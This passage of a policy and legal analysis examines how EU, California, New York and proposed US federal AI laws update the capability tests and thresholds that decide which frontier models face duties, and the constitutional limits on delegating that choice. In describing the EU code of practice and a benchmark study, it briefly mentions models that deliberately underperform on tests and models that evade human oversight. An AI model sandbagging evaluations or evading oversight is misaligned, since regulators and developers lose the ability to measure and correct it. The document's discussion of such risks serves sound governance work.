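California's SB 53 uses the same recommend-only approach. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power before passing the act.

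The Department is unlikely to recommend a capability test. The act directs it to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before they train or deploy a model whether the law covers them. Compute meets all three criteria better than a test score, which doesn't exist until after training. To recommend a test, the Department would have to argue that better coverage of dangerous models outweighs these preferences.

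If the Department did recommend an update, the legislature would have to pass it like any other bill. Either house could reject it, and the governor could veto it, as Newsom did with SB 1047. Most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year. SB 53 itself moved fairly fast. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An urgency bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

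New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, also puts its 10^26 FLOP figure in the statute. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and lets that office make rules. A general power to make rules under an act doesn't normally let an agency replace a number in the act. The office can settle details such as what developers must report, but it would need an express power to change the definitions that determine who has to report.

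Congress could make both states' arrangements largely irrelevant by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in areas such as safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary of the bill lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The federal government would then be responsible for the thresholds, and the Department of Technology's yearly report would have little effect on them.

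### The three routes on one calendar

To compare the delays, suppose that on 1 January 2027 everybody agrees that a test is out of date and which test should replace it. The US column is based on a hypothetical federal law that covers tests and has the FRONTIER Act's 180-day wait. The actual bill lets the Under Secretary change only compute and money thresholds. In this example, each agency takes four months to write its draft, which in the EU includes consulting experts. The US agency then accepts comments for 60 days and takes three months to answer them.

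| Stage | EU delegated act | US federal rule | California statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text ready | 1 May 2027 | 1 May 2027 | February 2027 |
| Final decision | 1 May 2027 | 1 October 2027 | By mid-October 2027 |
| In force | 1 August 2027, or 1 November with an extension | 29 March 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Update lag | 7 or 10 months | About 15 months | 12 months |

The legislature is faster than the US agency here, mainly because the federal rule takes effect only after a 180-day wait. With the usual 30 days, it would take effect at the end of October 2027, about ten months after the start. Developers need some time to prepare, but a long wait keeps the outdated test in force longer.

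The example favors the legislature because it assumes that everybody agrees. If a California bill failed in September 2027, the new test would normally be delayed until January 2029, whereas an agency that missed its target by a month would finish only a month late. The seven-month figure for the EU also assumes that the Commission starts at once, which it did not do with the compute threshold.

### Agencies or legislators

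The best argument for letting agencies update tests is that legislatures often can't agree, even on matters they consider urgent. In September 2026 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", while President Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. If Congress struggles to pass a first law after years of debate, it is unlikely to pass another every year to replace a chemistry benchmark.

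Amending a statute to update a test also opens its other provisions to dispute. A legislator who wants weaker audits can demand them in return for supporting a better test. An agency can update the test without reopening the rest of the law, and it can hire people who know why a test has stopped working.

One argument for leaving the decision with legislators is that a threshold determines which companies carry a legal burden, which is a political choice. Changing the test can shift that burden by accident, as in the example where a harder Chemistry Test released all 30 models from audits. Voters can remove a legislator who supports such a change, but they have much less control over an agency official. Constitutional law also limits how much authority a legislature can delegate.

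Agencies face political pressure, as legislatures do. France and Germany pressed the Commission for a higher threshold to help their own companies. The EU's experience also weakens the claim that agencies act quickly. The Commission left the old figure in place even though it knew about the problem, had expert support and had the legal power to make the change.

On balance, there is a good case for letting agencies choose the test, but a weaker one for letting them set the level of ability that triggers a duty. A legislature adds little by voting on technical matters such as whether a set of chemistry questions has leaked. Setting the level is a decision about how much risk to accept, such as whether the law should cover models as good as an experienced chemist or only those as good as a world-leading one. If the statute describes the required level of ability, the legislature keeps that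 decision and an agency can still replace the test.

Such a statute would still need a way to deal with an agency that does nothing. The FRONTIER Act has a simple one. Its review every two years would require the Under Secretary to publish a decision and the reasons for it, even if no threshold changed. Companies, researchers and Congress could then challenge those reasons. The EU AI Act has no equivalent for Article 51(3), so the Commission can leave the threshold and benchmarks as they are without publishing an explanation.

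## Leaving updates to codes of practice, standards bodies and developers

A legislature can also write a general duty, such as assessing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and let people closer to the technology decide which tests satisfy it. The EU relies on a code of practice that outside experts drafted, and the AI Act allows for technical standards later. California leaves the choice to each large developer. A developer can replace a test within days, but the European standards bodies have so far been slower than the EU legislature.

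### What the EU code requires of a test

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They spent nine months on it, with several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and other experts, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter is for developers whose models are already in the AI Act's strictest tier, so the tests it covers are used to help decide whether a developer may release a model and with what safeguards, not which models enter the tier.

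The chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for each systemic risk (Measure 3.2) but names no benchmark, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Developers can use question sets, benchmarks, expert attacks on the model, trials with human users or other methods, but they must include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected abilities. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

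Appendix 3 adds quality requirements:

- Results must be accurate in the test setting, be a fair guide to behaviour outside it, and be reproducible. One example of good practice is keeping test data out of training.
- Testers must bring out the model's full ability, with at least the skill and tools that a likely misuser would have. They must also guard against a model that deliberately does badly.
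- Testing teams need relevant expertise, enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with few safeguards. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.
- Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer searches properly and can't find any.

A developer that kept using a leaked test would probably break these rules even if nobody had amended the code. A fixed reference to the same test would protect the developer.

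Each developer also sets its own thresholds, which the code calls systemic risk tiers. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. If a new model passes the developer's highest biology tier, the developer has to define a higher one and find a way to measure it, rather than simply report that the model has reached the top of the scale.

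### An exemption based on benchmark scores

One part of the code attaches a consequence to benchmark scores. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.

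Suppose a reference model and a new model both score 97 percent on an easy virology test, but on a hard one the reference model scores 60 percent and the new model scores 72. Judged on the easy test alone, the new model looks no more capable and could avoid outside evaluation, whereas with the hard test the developer would have to explain why a 12-point increase doesn't matter.

The code provides some protection against this. The benchmarks must be state of the art, the developer must allow for measurement error, and it can't use the exemption if it knows of other differences that would materially increase the risk. But the developer picks the benchmarks. To challenge the exemption on the scores alone, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) would have to argue that the easy test was out of date.

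### How the code keeps up

The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as best at the time. The requirement therefore changes as the field advances, without an amendment. It is also stricter than SB 1047's reference to "commonly used" benchmarks, which could have included saturated ones.

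The drawback is that nobody can look up what the state of the art is. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample for developers, based mainly on the code and partly on SB 53, and METR warns that it does not believe the sample is state of the art. If a leading evaluator doesn't think its own draft meets that standard, a smaller developer will struggle to know when its tests are good enough.

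Developers must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. When they update a framework, they must record how and why they changed it, with a version number and date, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the update.

Changing the code itself takes longer. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had also suggested a two-year cycle, but they wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The FAQ mentions a possible streamlined process and further guidance, but no emergency procedure.

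Signatories then choose whether to sign the new version, and they can withdraw from the code at any time. A revision that required harder tests would therefore bind only the companies that accepted it. This gives developers some bargaining power over the text, although leaving has disadvantages. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code. A company outside the code must prove that it complies in other ways, for example by comparing its measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information and model access.

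The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which works on applying the code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed clauses that let a developer go ahead because a competitor has released something unsafe. The AI Office said developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Members could use the taskforce to agree quickly that a test has become too easy. But it brings together the regulator and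 the companies it regulates, and the researchers who find flaws in tests often work for neither.

### Whether popular benchmarks cover the code's risks

The drafters could have made the code more certain by listing benchmarks that developers already used, but *Bench-2-CoP* suggests that such a list would have missed most of what the code is about. For the paper, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) selected five benchmarks from the public documents of five large developers. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, for a total of 194,955 questions.

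They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the questions by 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies from the code, after comparing its labels with those of human experts on 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. That is good enough for broad totals, though any single label could be wrong.

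| What the question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make up facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The researchers also worked out which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each of the code's four main risks. By their count, 88.2 percent of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7 percent to CBRN risks, 0.8 percent to cyberattacks and 0.4 percent to loss of control. Even these figures overstate how well the questions cover the risks. Nearly all of the 3,396 questions counted under CBRN test a general tendency towards harmful or unlawful behaviour. The manipulation total comes largely from ordinary factual questions, because the researchers treat a wrong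 answer as a made-up fact, although getting a history question wrong shows very little about a model's ability to manipulate voters.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. The study left out coding tests such as HumanEval, which might give some evidence of cyber skills, and SecureBio, a biology test that it found OpenAI and Anthropic using. Its count of 115,700 questions for MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, appears to include about 100,000 practice questions, since the test has only about 14,000. Removing them would lower the totals for made-up facts but wouldn't raise the number of questions about evading oversight.

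The study shows that popularity is a poor way to choose tests for a safety law, because a developer could run all 194,955 questions and learn almost nothing about whether its model could help make a weapon. This doesn't mean that developers fail to test for dangerous abilities, since the 2026 system cards describe many specialised tests for them.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard would give developers more legal protection than the code. The European Parliament's research service points out that only harmonised standards carry a presumption of compliance, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool. A regulator that thought a developer had not complied would have to rebut that presumption.

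The route to a standard has five main steps:

1. The Commission sends a request, with topics and a deadline, to the European standards organisations. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC.
2. Experts draft the standard in a joint technical committee. They come mostly through national standards bodies.
3. The national bodies comment and vote.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks it against the request and can then cite it in the Official Journal, which starts the presumption.

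In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, more than three years after the request, and the others were still in development. The delay was one reason EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

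The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work took as long as before, the first standard would appear in mid-2030. A standard on capability testing might be quicker because it would cover a narrower subject. Even so, a standard that named particular benchmarks could be out of date when it was published. The slow process is better suited to rules that rarely need updating, such as how to check for contamination or report a margin of error.

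The process also has an accountability problem. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about it to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, it argued that CEN and CENELEC don't have to publish the drafters' names or the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests. The European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission in a decision of 25 November 2026. Two days later, the Ombudsman's office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness about how the organisations develop AI standards.

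### NIST's guidance on evaluations

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) writes guidance on how to run tests and also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models, NIST AI 800-2. It covers choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose of the evaluation, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. A related report, NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on similar questions. A legal threshold should usually depend on the second, because a legislature is concerned with a model's general ability in a subject such as chemistry rather than its answers to 500 particular questions.

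NIST can revise its guidance without a full rulemaking because the guidance isn't binding. Other laws can still give it some legal weight. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks. A developer could cite NIST's guide in its framework, but the act doesn't require it to follow the guide. A law that made NIST's future revisions binding would have the same difficulties as any other moving reference.

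### Developers' own frameworks under SB 53

SB 53 gives developers the most freedom, because each large developer writes the safety framework it must follow. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

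The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer ignores its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. But a developer can lower its own standard as long as it publishes the change and a justification, because the act gives no official the power to reject the justification as weak.

A developer can also change a test without changing its framework. If the framework describes the threshold as "substantial help to a beginner making a biological weapon", the developer can switch from one virology test to another without editing those words. It's unclear whether that counts as a material modification, because the act doesn't define the term. The public might learn of the switch only from the next model's report. Anthropic's plan to drop its DNA-screening test, for example, appeared in a system card.

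OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 shows how much a company can change at once. The old version sorted models into low, medium, high and critical levels, and the new one kept only high and critical. This removed the "Medium" level for autonomy eight months after OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that had helped to measure it. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved it to other policies. It added a clause that allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The EU taskforce discussed this kind of clause in 2026.

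OpenAI published these changes with an explanation. SB 53 was not yet law, but a similar announcement today would probably satisfy its requirement to justify such changes. The EU code, which OpenAI has since signed, would make one of the changes harder because harmful manipulation is among the four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI can still choose how to test for manipulation under the code.

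### Expertise against independence

Developers are often the first to know when a test has stopped working, as OpenAI was with SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic was with its DNA-screening test. They also have unreleased models, the staff to build new tests and the computing power to run them.

Developers benefit when a test makes their model look less dangerous, and they make many small choices that can change the result. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have helped. This was a cautious choice, but another developer could count refusals as failures and make its model look much safer.

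Differences like this make results hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers' biological evaluations differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena suggests that the next revision of the code include a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that each developer would have to explain its choice. The AI Office could then see which companies' choices were unusual. This would be useful and would still allow the tests to change, but it wouldn't prevent developers from making bad choices, even if they explained them well.

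Critics also object that regulators mostly have to take developers' word for their results. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November open letter in which several civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

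Supporters of the EU's approach can answer that the regulator no longer depends entirely on those declarations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The code's outside evaluators provide another check, though the developer appoints them. California has penalties for breaking a published framework, but SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use third parties, not to have their models tested by them.

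The EU's division of work is the better model for a legislature that wants to leave tests to developers. Developers can replace tests quickly but can't remove a risk from the list. The regulator can also run its own test if a result looks doubtful. The main weakness is that a signatory can leave the code or decline to sign a stricter version. A legislature could fix this by putting the list of risks and the basic quality rules in the law itself. In the United States, it would also have to keep the final decision with a public body, because letting private companies set binding rules for others invites a constitutional challenge.

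## Constitutional limits on delegating the choice of test

Courts in the United States and the EU give a public agency a lot of freedom to choose a capability test, as long as the legislature has made clear what the test is for. They are much stricter when a private body makes the choice, which matters because companies, universities and nonprofits publish most benchmarks. A law can safely use a private benchmark if an official decides to adopt it, but it faces much greater legal risk if it adopts every future edition in advance, especially in some US states.

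No court appears to have ruled on a law that names an AI capability test. The leading cases concern tariffs, coal, telephone fees, horse racing, injured workers and vacuum cleaners, so how they apply to AI has to be inferred.

### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can delegate it. The main rule, from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), is that Congress must provide an "intelligible principle" for the delegate to follow. A tariff act let the president adjust import duties to equalise production costs at home and abroad. After President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide, an importer argued that only Congress could do that. The Supreme Court upheld the act because it gave the president such a principle.

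The rule is lenient. The Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. In 2025 it decided a case that could have made the rule stricter. Telecoms carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contributions every quarter. Opponents argued that Congress had in effect let the FCC set a tax. The justices rejected the challenge by six votes to three, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*.

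In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court repeated that Congress must make clear "the general policy" an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the telecoms statute specified who had to pay, what the money was for, and six principles for the FCC to follow. The challengers also wanted a numerical cap, but the Court did not require one. By the same reasoning, Congress would not have to put a pass mark in an AI statute. The telecoms statute also defines universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the FCC must update as technology advances, which is close to telling an agency to keep its tests current.

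The nondelegation rule still has some force. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* stresses that the amount of discretion Congress can give depends on how broad the power is. A statute that told an agency to regulate "advanced AI" using any tests it liked would be at some risk of being struck down, but one that described a danger, as Executive Order 14110 did with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, should easily survive a challenge.

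The Court could still tighten the rule. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the Court's past decisions don't prevent it from striking down a statute in the future. But the justices don't seem to be in a hurry to do so. In June 2026 they declined to hear a refrigerant company's case that would have let them change or replace the rule (Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*).

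### Private bodies and the horseracing cases

The Supreme Court was much stricter about private power in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that this let some companies regulate others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a new coal law. Private boards of producers still proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court accepted the boards because they "function subordinately" to the commission. This is still the basic rule, and it explains the other half of the 2025 telecoms decision. A private company calculated the figures for the FCC's fund, but the FCC could revise them before they took effect. The Court also noted that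 the company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic".

Carter Coal complicates laws that rely on AI capability tests because some benchmark publishers, including OpenAI, also develop AI models. A statute that automatically adopted new editions of their benchmarks would let them change the rules for their competitors.

A dispute over horse racing is the best recent guide to these limits. In 2020 Congress appointed a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve the rules but could check only that they were consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC answered that it had no power to question the Authority's views. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi,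 held that this arrangement was unconstitutional because it made the private body superior to the agency.

Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Authority still drafts the rules, but the FTC can now replace any it disagrees with. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law have upheld its rulemaking provisions, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

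The courts disagree about whether the Authority's enforcement powers are constitutional. The Authority can investigate, search premises, issue fines and sue, and the FTC reviews fines only afterwards. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote for the Fifth Circuit in June that this is unconstitutional. A fine takes effect at once unless an official suspends it, so in the court's view any review comes too late. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could control enforcement by writing rules for it and could review each penalty afresh.

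In August 2026 the government and the Authority both asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) urged the Court to take the Fifth Circuit case and put the Sixth Circuit one on hold. The Fifth Circuit has suspended its ruling in the meantime.

The government's brief gives the example of the Authority watching a video of a race and deciding that a jockey had used the whip too often. An FTC judge could then watch the same video and decide again, so the Authority's decision would amount to a recommendation. An agency that can rerun a benchmark could similarly review a private tester's result. Its position would be weaker if the test was secret, or if the developer had to withdraw its model before the agency could check the score.

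The dispute also bears on the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors. The Under Secretary could revoke an assessor's licence. The Fifth Circuit cited a similar power when it explained why the private body that polices stockbrokers is under firmer control than the Authority. But if an assessor's verdict alone could block a release or trigger a fine, developers could use the Fifth Circuit's reasoning against it.

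Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, contends that directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. The Fifth Circuit rejected that claim for the horseracing Authority because the Authority isn't a government entity under current precedent. If the Supreme Court agreed with Berry, Congress would find it harder to give binding powers to a benchmark publisher's board.

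### When an agency changes which models are covered

An agency can lose in court for going beyond what the statute allows, even if Congress was allowed to delegate the choice. This is probably the bigger risk for a federal AI agency. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog suggests that the Supreme Court left the intelligible principle alone partly because it had already found other ways to restrain agencies.

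For 40 years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Suppose a law covers models with "advanced chemical capabilities" and an agency decides that a score of 30 percent on the Chemistry Test qualifies. A developer could argue that 30 percent isn't advanced in any ordinary sense, and the judge would not have to defer to the agency.

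Congress can avoid much of this by expressly giving the decision to the agency. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can do this, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of a pesticide law that defines "pest" to include any organism the agency's head declares to be one. An AI law could likewise cover any model that reaches the scores the agency sets for an ability the law describes. The agency would still have to explain why its test measured that ability, but judges tend to respect such technical judgements.

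Without such wording, the agency has less freedom to change the test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a regulation can clarify a statutory definition but generally can't override it. Even an express power to "modify" a rule does not cover "basic and fundamental changes" to Congress's scheme, as the Supreme Court repeated in 2023 when it blocked President Biden's student loan cancellation. An agency that could modify a compute threshold would therefore be unwise to replace it with a biology test.

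The major questions doctrine is another limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think that defining "frontier AI" could plausibly count as a major question in some settings. That seems right if an agency used a vague older statute to regulate the whole AI industry. The doctrine seems unlikely to apply if an agency replaced a leaked test with a clean one and the same ten developers remained covered. A harder case, between these two, is a new test that tripled the number of companies facing audits. Those companies would have a reasonable argument that Congress should have made that decision.

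### Moving references in the states

Congress, unlike federal agencies, can adopt future editions of a private document. Van Arsdale and Frazier point out that the federal definition of a drug refers to the US Pharmacopoeia, a private publication, and changes when it does. State constitutions often give legislatures less freedom to do this.

A Pennsylvania case closely resembles the problem of a revised benchmark. A 1996 law required injured workers' impairment to be rated under the "most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. Workers who scored below 50 percent could lose their status as totally disabled, which put a time limit on their benefits. The guide was in its fourth edition when the law passed, but Mary Ann Protz, who had injured her knee, was rated under the sixth and scored 10 percent.

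In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck the provision down. The legislature had set no policy for the association to follow when it revised the guide, and had no way to control the result. The association, a private group, could therefore have made benefits easier or harder to get for any reason. In 2018 the legislature passed a new version that fixed the reference to the sixth edition and lowered the threshold from 50 to 35 percent.

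In 1996, by contrast, New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld a reference to the latest edition of the same guide. The association writes the guide for doctors across the country, so it has little reason to adjust it to affect one state's benefits. This argument would support a law's reference to a benchmark that researchers use widely for their own purposes, but not to one whose publisher sells AI models or one that exists mainly to serve the law.

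California's courts have taken two approaches to laws that adopt another body's rules. In *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937) and *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the state's Supreme Court accepted references to existing rules but warned that adopting future rules is generally an invalid delegation. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the court allowed a proposed measure in the city of Alhambra to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs, even though that average would change without a vote in Alhambra. The court reasoned that the measure settled the basic policy and that Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay, which protected Alhambra from an absurd result.

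Under *Kugler*, a California statute that adopts future versions of a benchmark might survive if the legislature described the ability it cared about and something prevented a sudden change in difficulty. That safeguard is missing if the publisher is free to make the test twice as hard. State agencies have less choice, because when they cite an outside document in a regulation, they must normally give its title and date, unless a statute or other law requires them to follow later amendments.

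New York is stricter. In *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), its highest court struck down a law that made federal industry codes binding in the state as soon as someone filed them with the secretary of state. If the legislature couldn't let the federal government write its future rules, it would struggle to let a benchmark publisher do so. New York even amended its constitution in 1959 so that its income tax could follow changes in federal tax law. In *Fink v. Cole* (1951), the court held that the legislature could not give the Jockey Club, a private corporation, the power to license horse owners, trainers and jockeys.

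New York also limits its agencies. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the same court struck down a health council's smoking rules because the council had made social policy choices that the legislature had repeatedly failed to make. An agency would be fairly safe choosing a chemistry test to measure a level of ability described in statute. Its decision would be at serious risk under *Boreali* if it had to determine for itself how dangerous a model must be before the law applied.

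### Essential elements in EU law

In the EU, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature authorise the Commission to supplement or amend only "non-essential elements" of a law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The essential elements must stay with Parliament and the Council, so that institutions that answer to voters and national governments make the main political choices.

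In a 2012 case about border patrols at sea, the EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as essential. The Council had a power to fill in details, and used it to let guards stop, search and seize ships. The Court annulled the measure because giving guards these powers required political choices between conflicting interests and could seriously affect people's fundamental rights. It also held that whether something is essential depends on objective factors that judges can review, so the legislature can't make something non-essential just by calling it that.

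EU courts applied this rule to a test method in a dispute over vacuum cleaners. An EU directive required energy labels to tell buyers how much energy a product consumes during use. The Commission's delegated act measured vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container. Dyson, which sells bagless machines, argued that this ignored how other machines perform as they fill with dust. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that information about energy consumption in actual use was an essential element of the directive, so the Commission could choose only a method that reflected it. A lower EU court annulled the delegated act in 2018.

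### Would a new benchmark change an essential element of Article 51?

Changing the test would usually not alter the essential choice in Article 51, which is to apply the strictest tier to general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro are ways to find the models that have them. If the Commission replaced a saturated science test with a harder one and set the cut-off to identify roughly the same leading group, it would change only the method of measurement. Article 51(3) provides for the Commission to make changes of this kind.

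Some changes would be riskier. If the Commission made Hobbhahn and colleagues' illustrative 65 percent cut-off on MMLU-Pro a rule for entering the tier, the rule would now cover almost every model that Vals AI has tested, including many well behind the frontier. A developer could argue that the Commission had replaced the legislature's comparison with a fixed and much lower standard. A rule based only on a biology test would have a different fault, similar to that of the test with an empty dust container, because the Act refers to general-purpose models and their most advanced capabilities.

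For benchmarks, Article 51(3) further limits the Commission by giving it only the power to "supplement". In a 2016 case about transport funding, the Court of Justice held that a power to supplement a law lets the Commission add detail in a separate act without altering the law's text, while a power to amend lets it change or delete non-essential parts. Naming tests, with scores that identify the most advanced models, looks like adding detail to the phrase "indicators and benchmarks", but setting a score that overrode the Act's definition would go beyond that. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about a pass mark that lies between the two.

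### The Meroni cases

Article 290 covers delegation to the Commission, and a line of cases that began with *Meroni v. High Authority* in 1958 covers delegation to other bodies. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a levy on scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. The Court held that an institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers under strict supervision, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

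The Court has since relaxed its approach to EU agencies. In 2014 it upheld the power of ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, to ban short selling in an emergency. ESMA had real discretion, but the law set out the conditions for using it and the courts could review its decisions. A private benchmark publisher has no comparable rules to follow.

*Meroni* doesn't restrict the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and it fits reasonably well with harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated such a standard as part of EU law and emphasised that the Commission requests, supervises and publicises it. That reasoning depends on an official step between the private text and its legal effect. A benchmark that became binding as soon as its developers published it would skip that step, and Parliament and the Council couldn't object to it as they can to a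 delegated act.

### Four model clauses

The ratings below apply these rules to four ways of delegating the choice of test. They are predictions, because no court has ruled on any of these clauses.

| Clause | US federal law | US states | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency picks tests for a capability described in the statute | Safe | Safe in California and New York | Safe if the tests fit the description |
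| An agency adopts a named edition of a private benchmark after review | Safe | Safe in California and New York | Safe |
| Future editions of a private benchmark bind automatically | Doubtful | Doubtful in California, likely invalid in New York | Likely invalid |
| A developer picks its own tests | Safe for its own safety duties, doubtful if its choice settles whether the law covers it | Same | Same |

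The agency clause is the easiest to defend, because a description such as the experienced-chemist standard gives the agency a clear policy to follow. In the EU, the Commission would also need a power that met Article 290. The clause becomes harder to defend as the description gets vaguer. A wording such as "models that pose unacceptable risks" might still satisfy the federal rule, but it would leave the agency with the kind of decision that the courts objected to in *Boreali* and the border patrol case.

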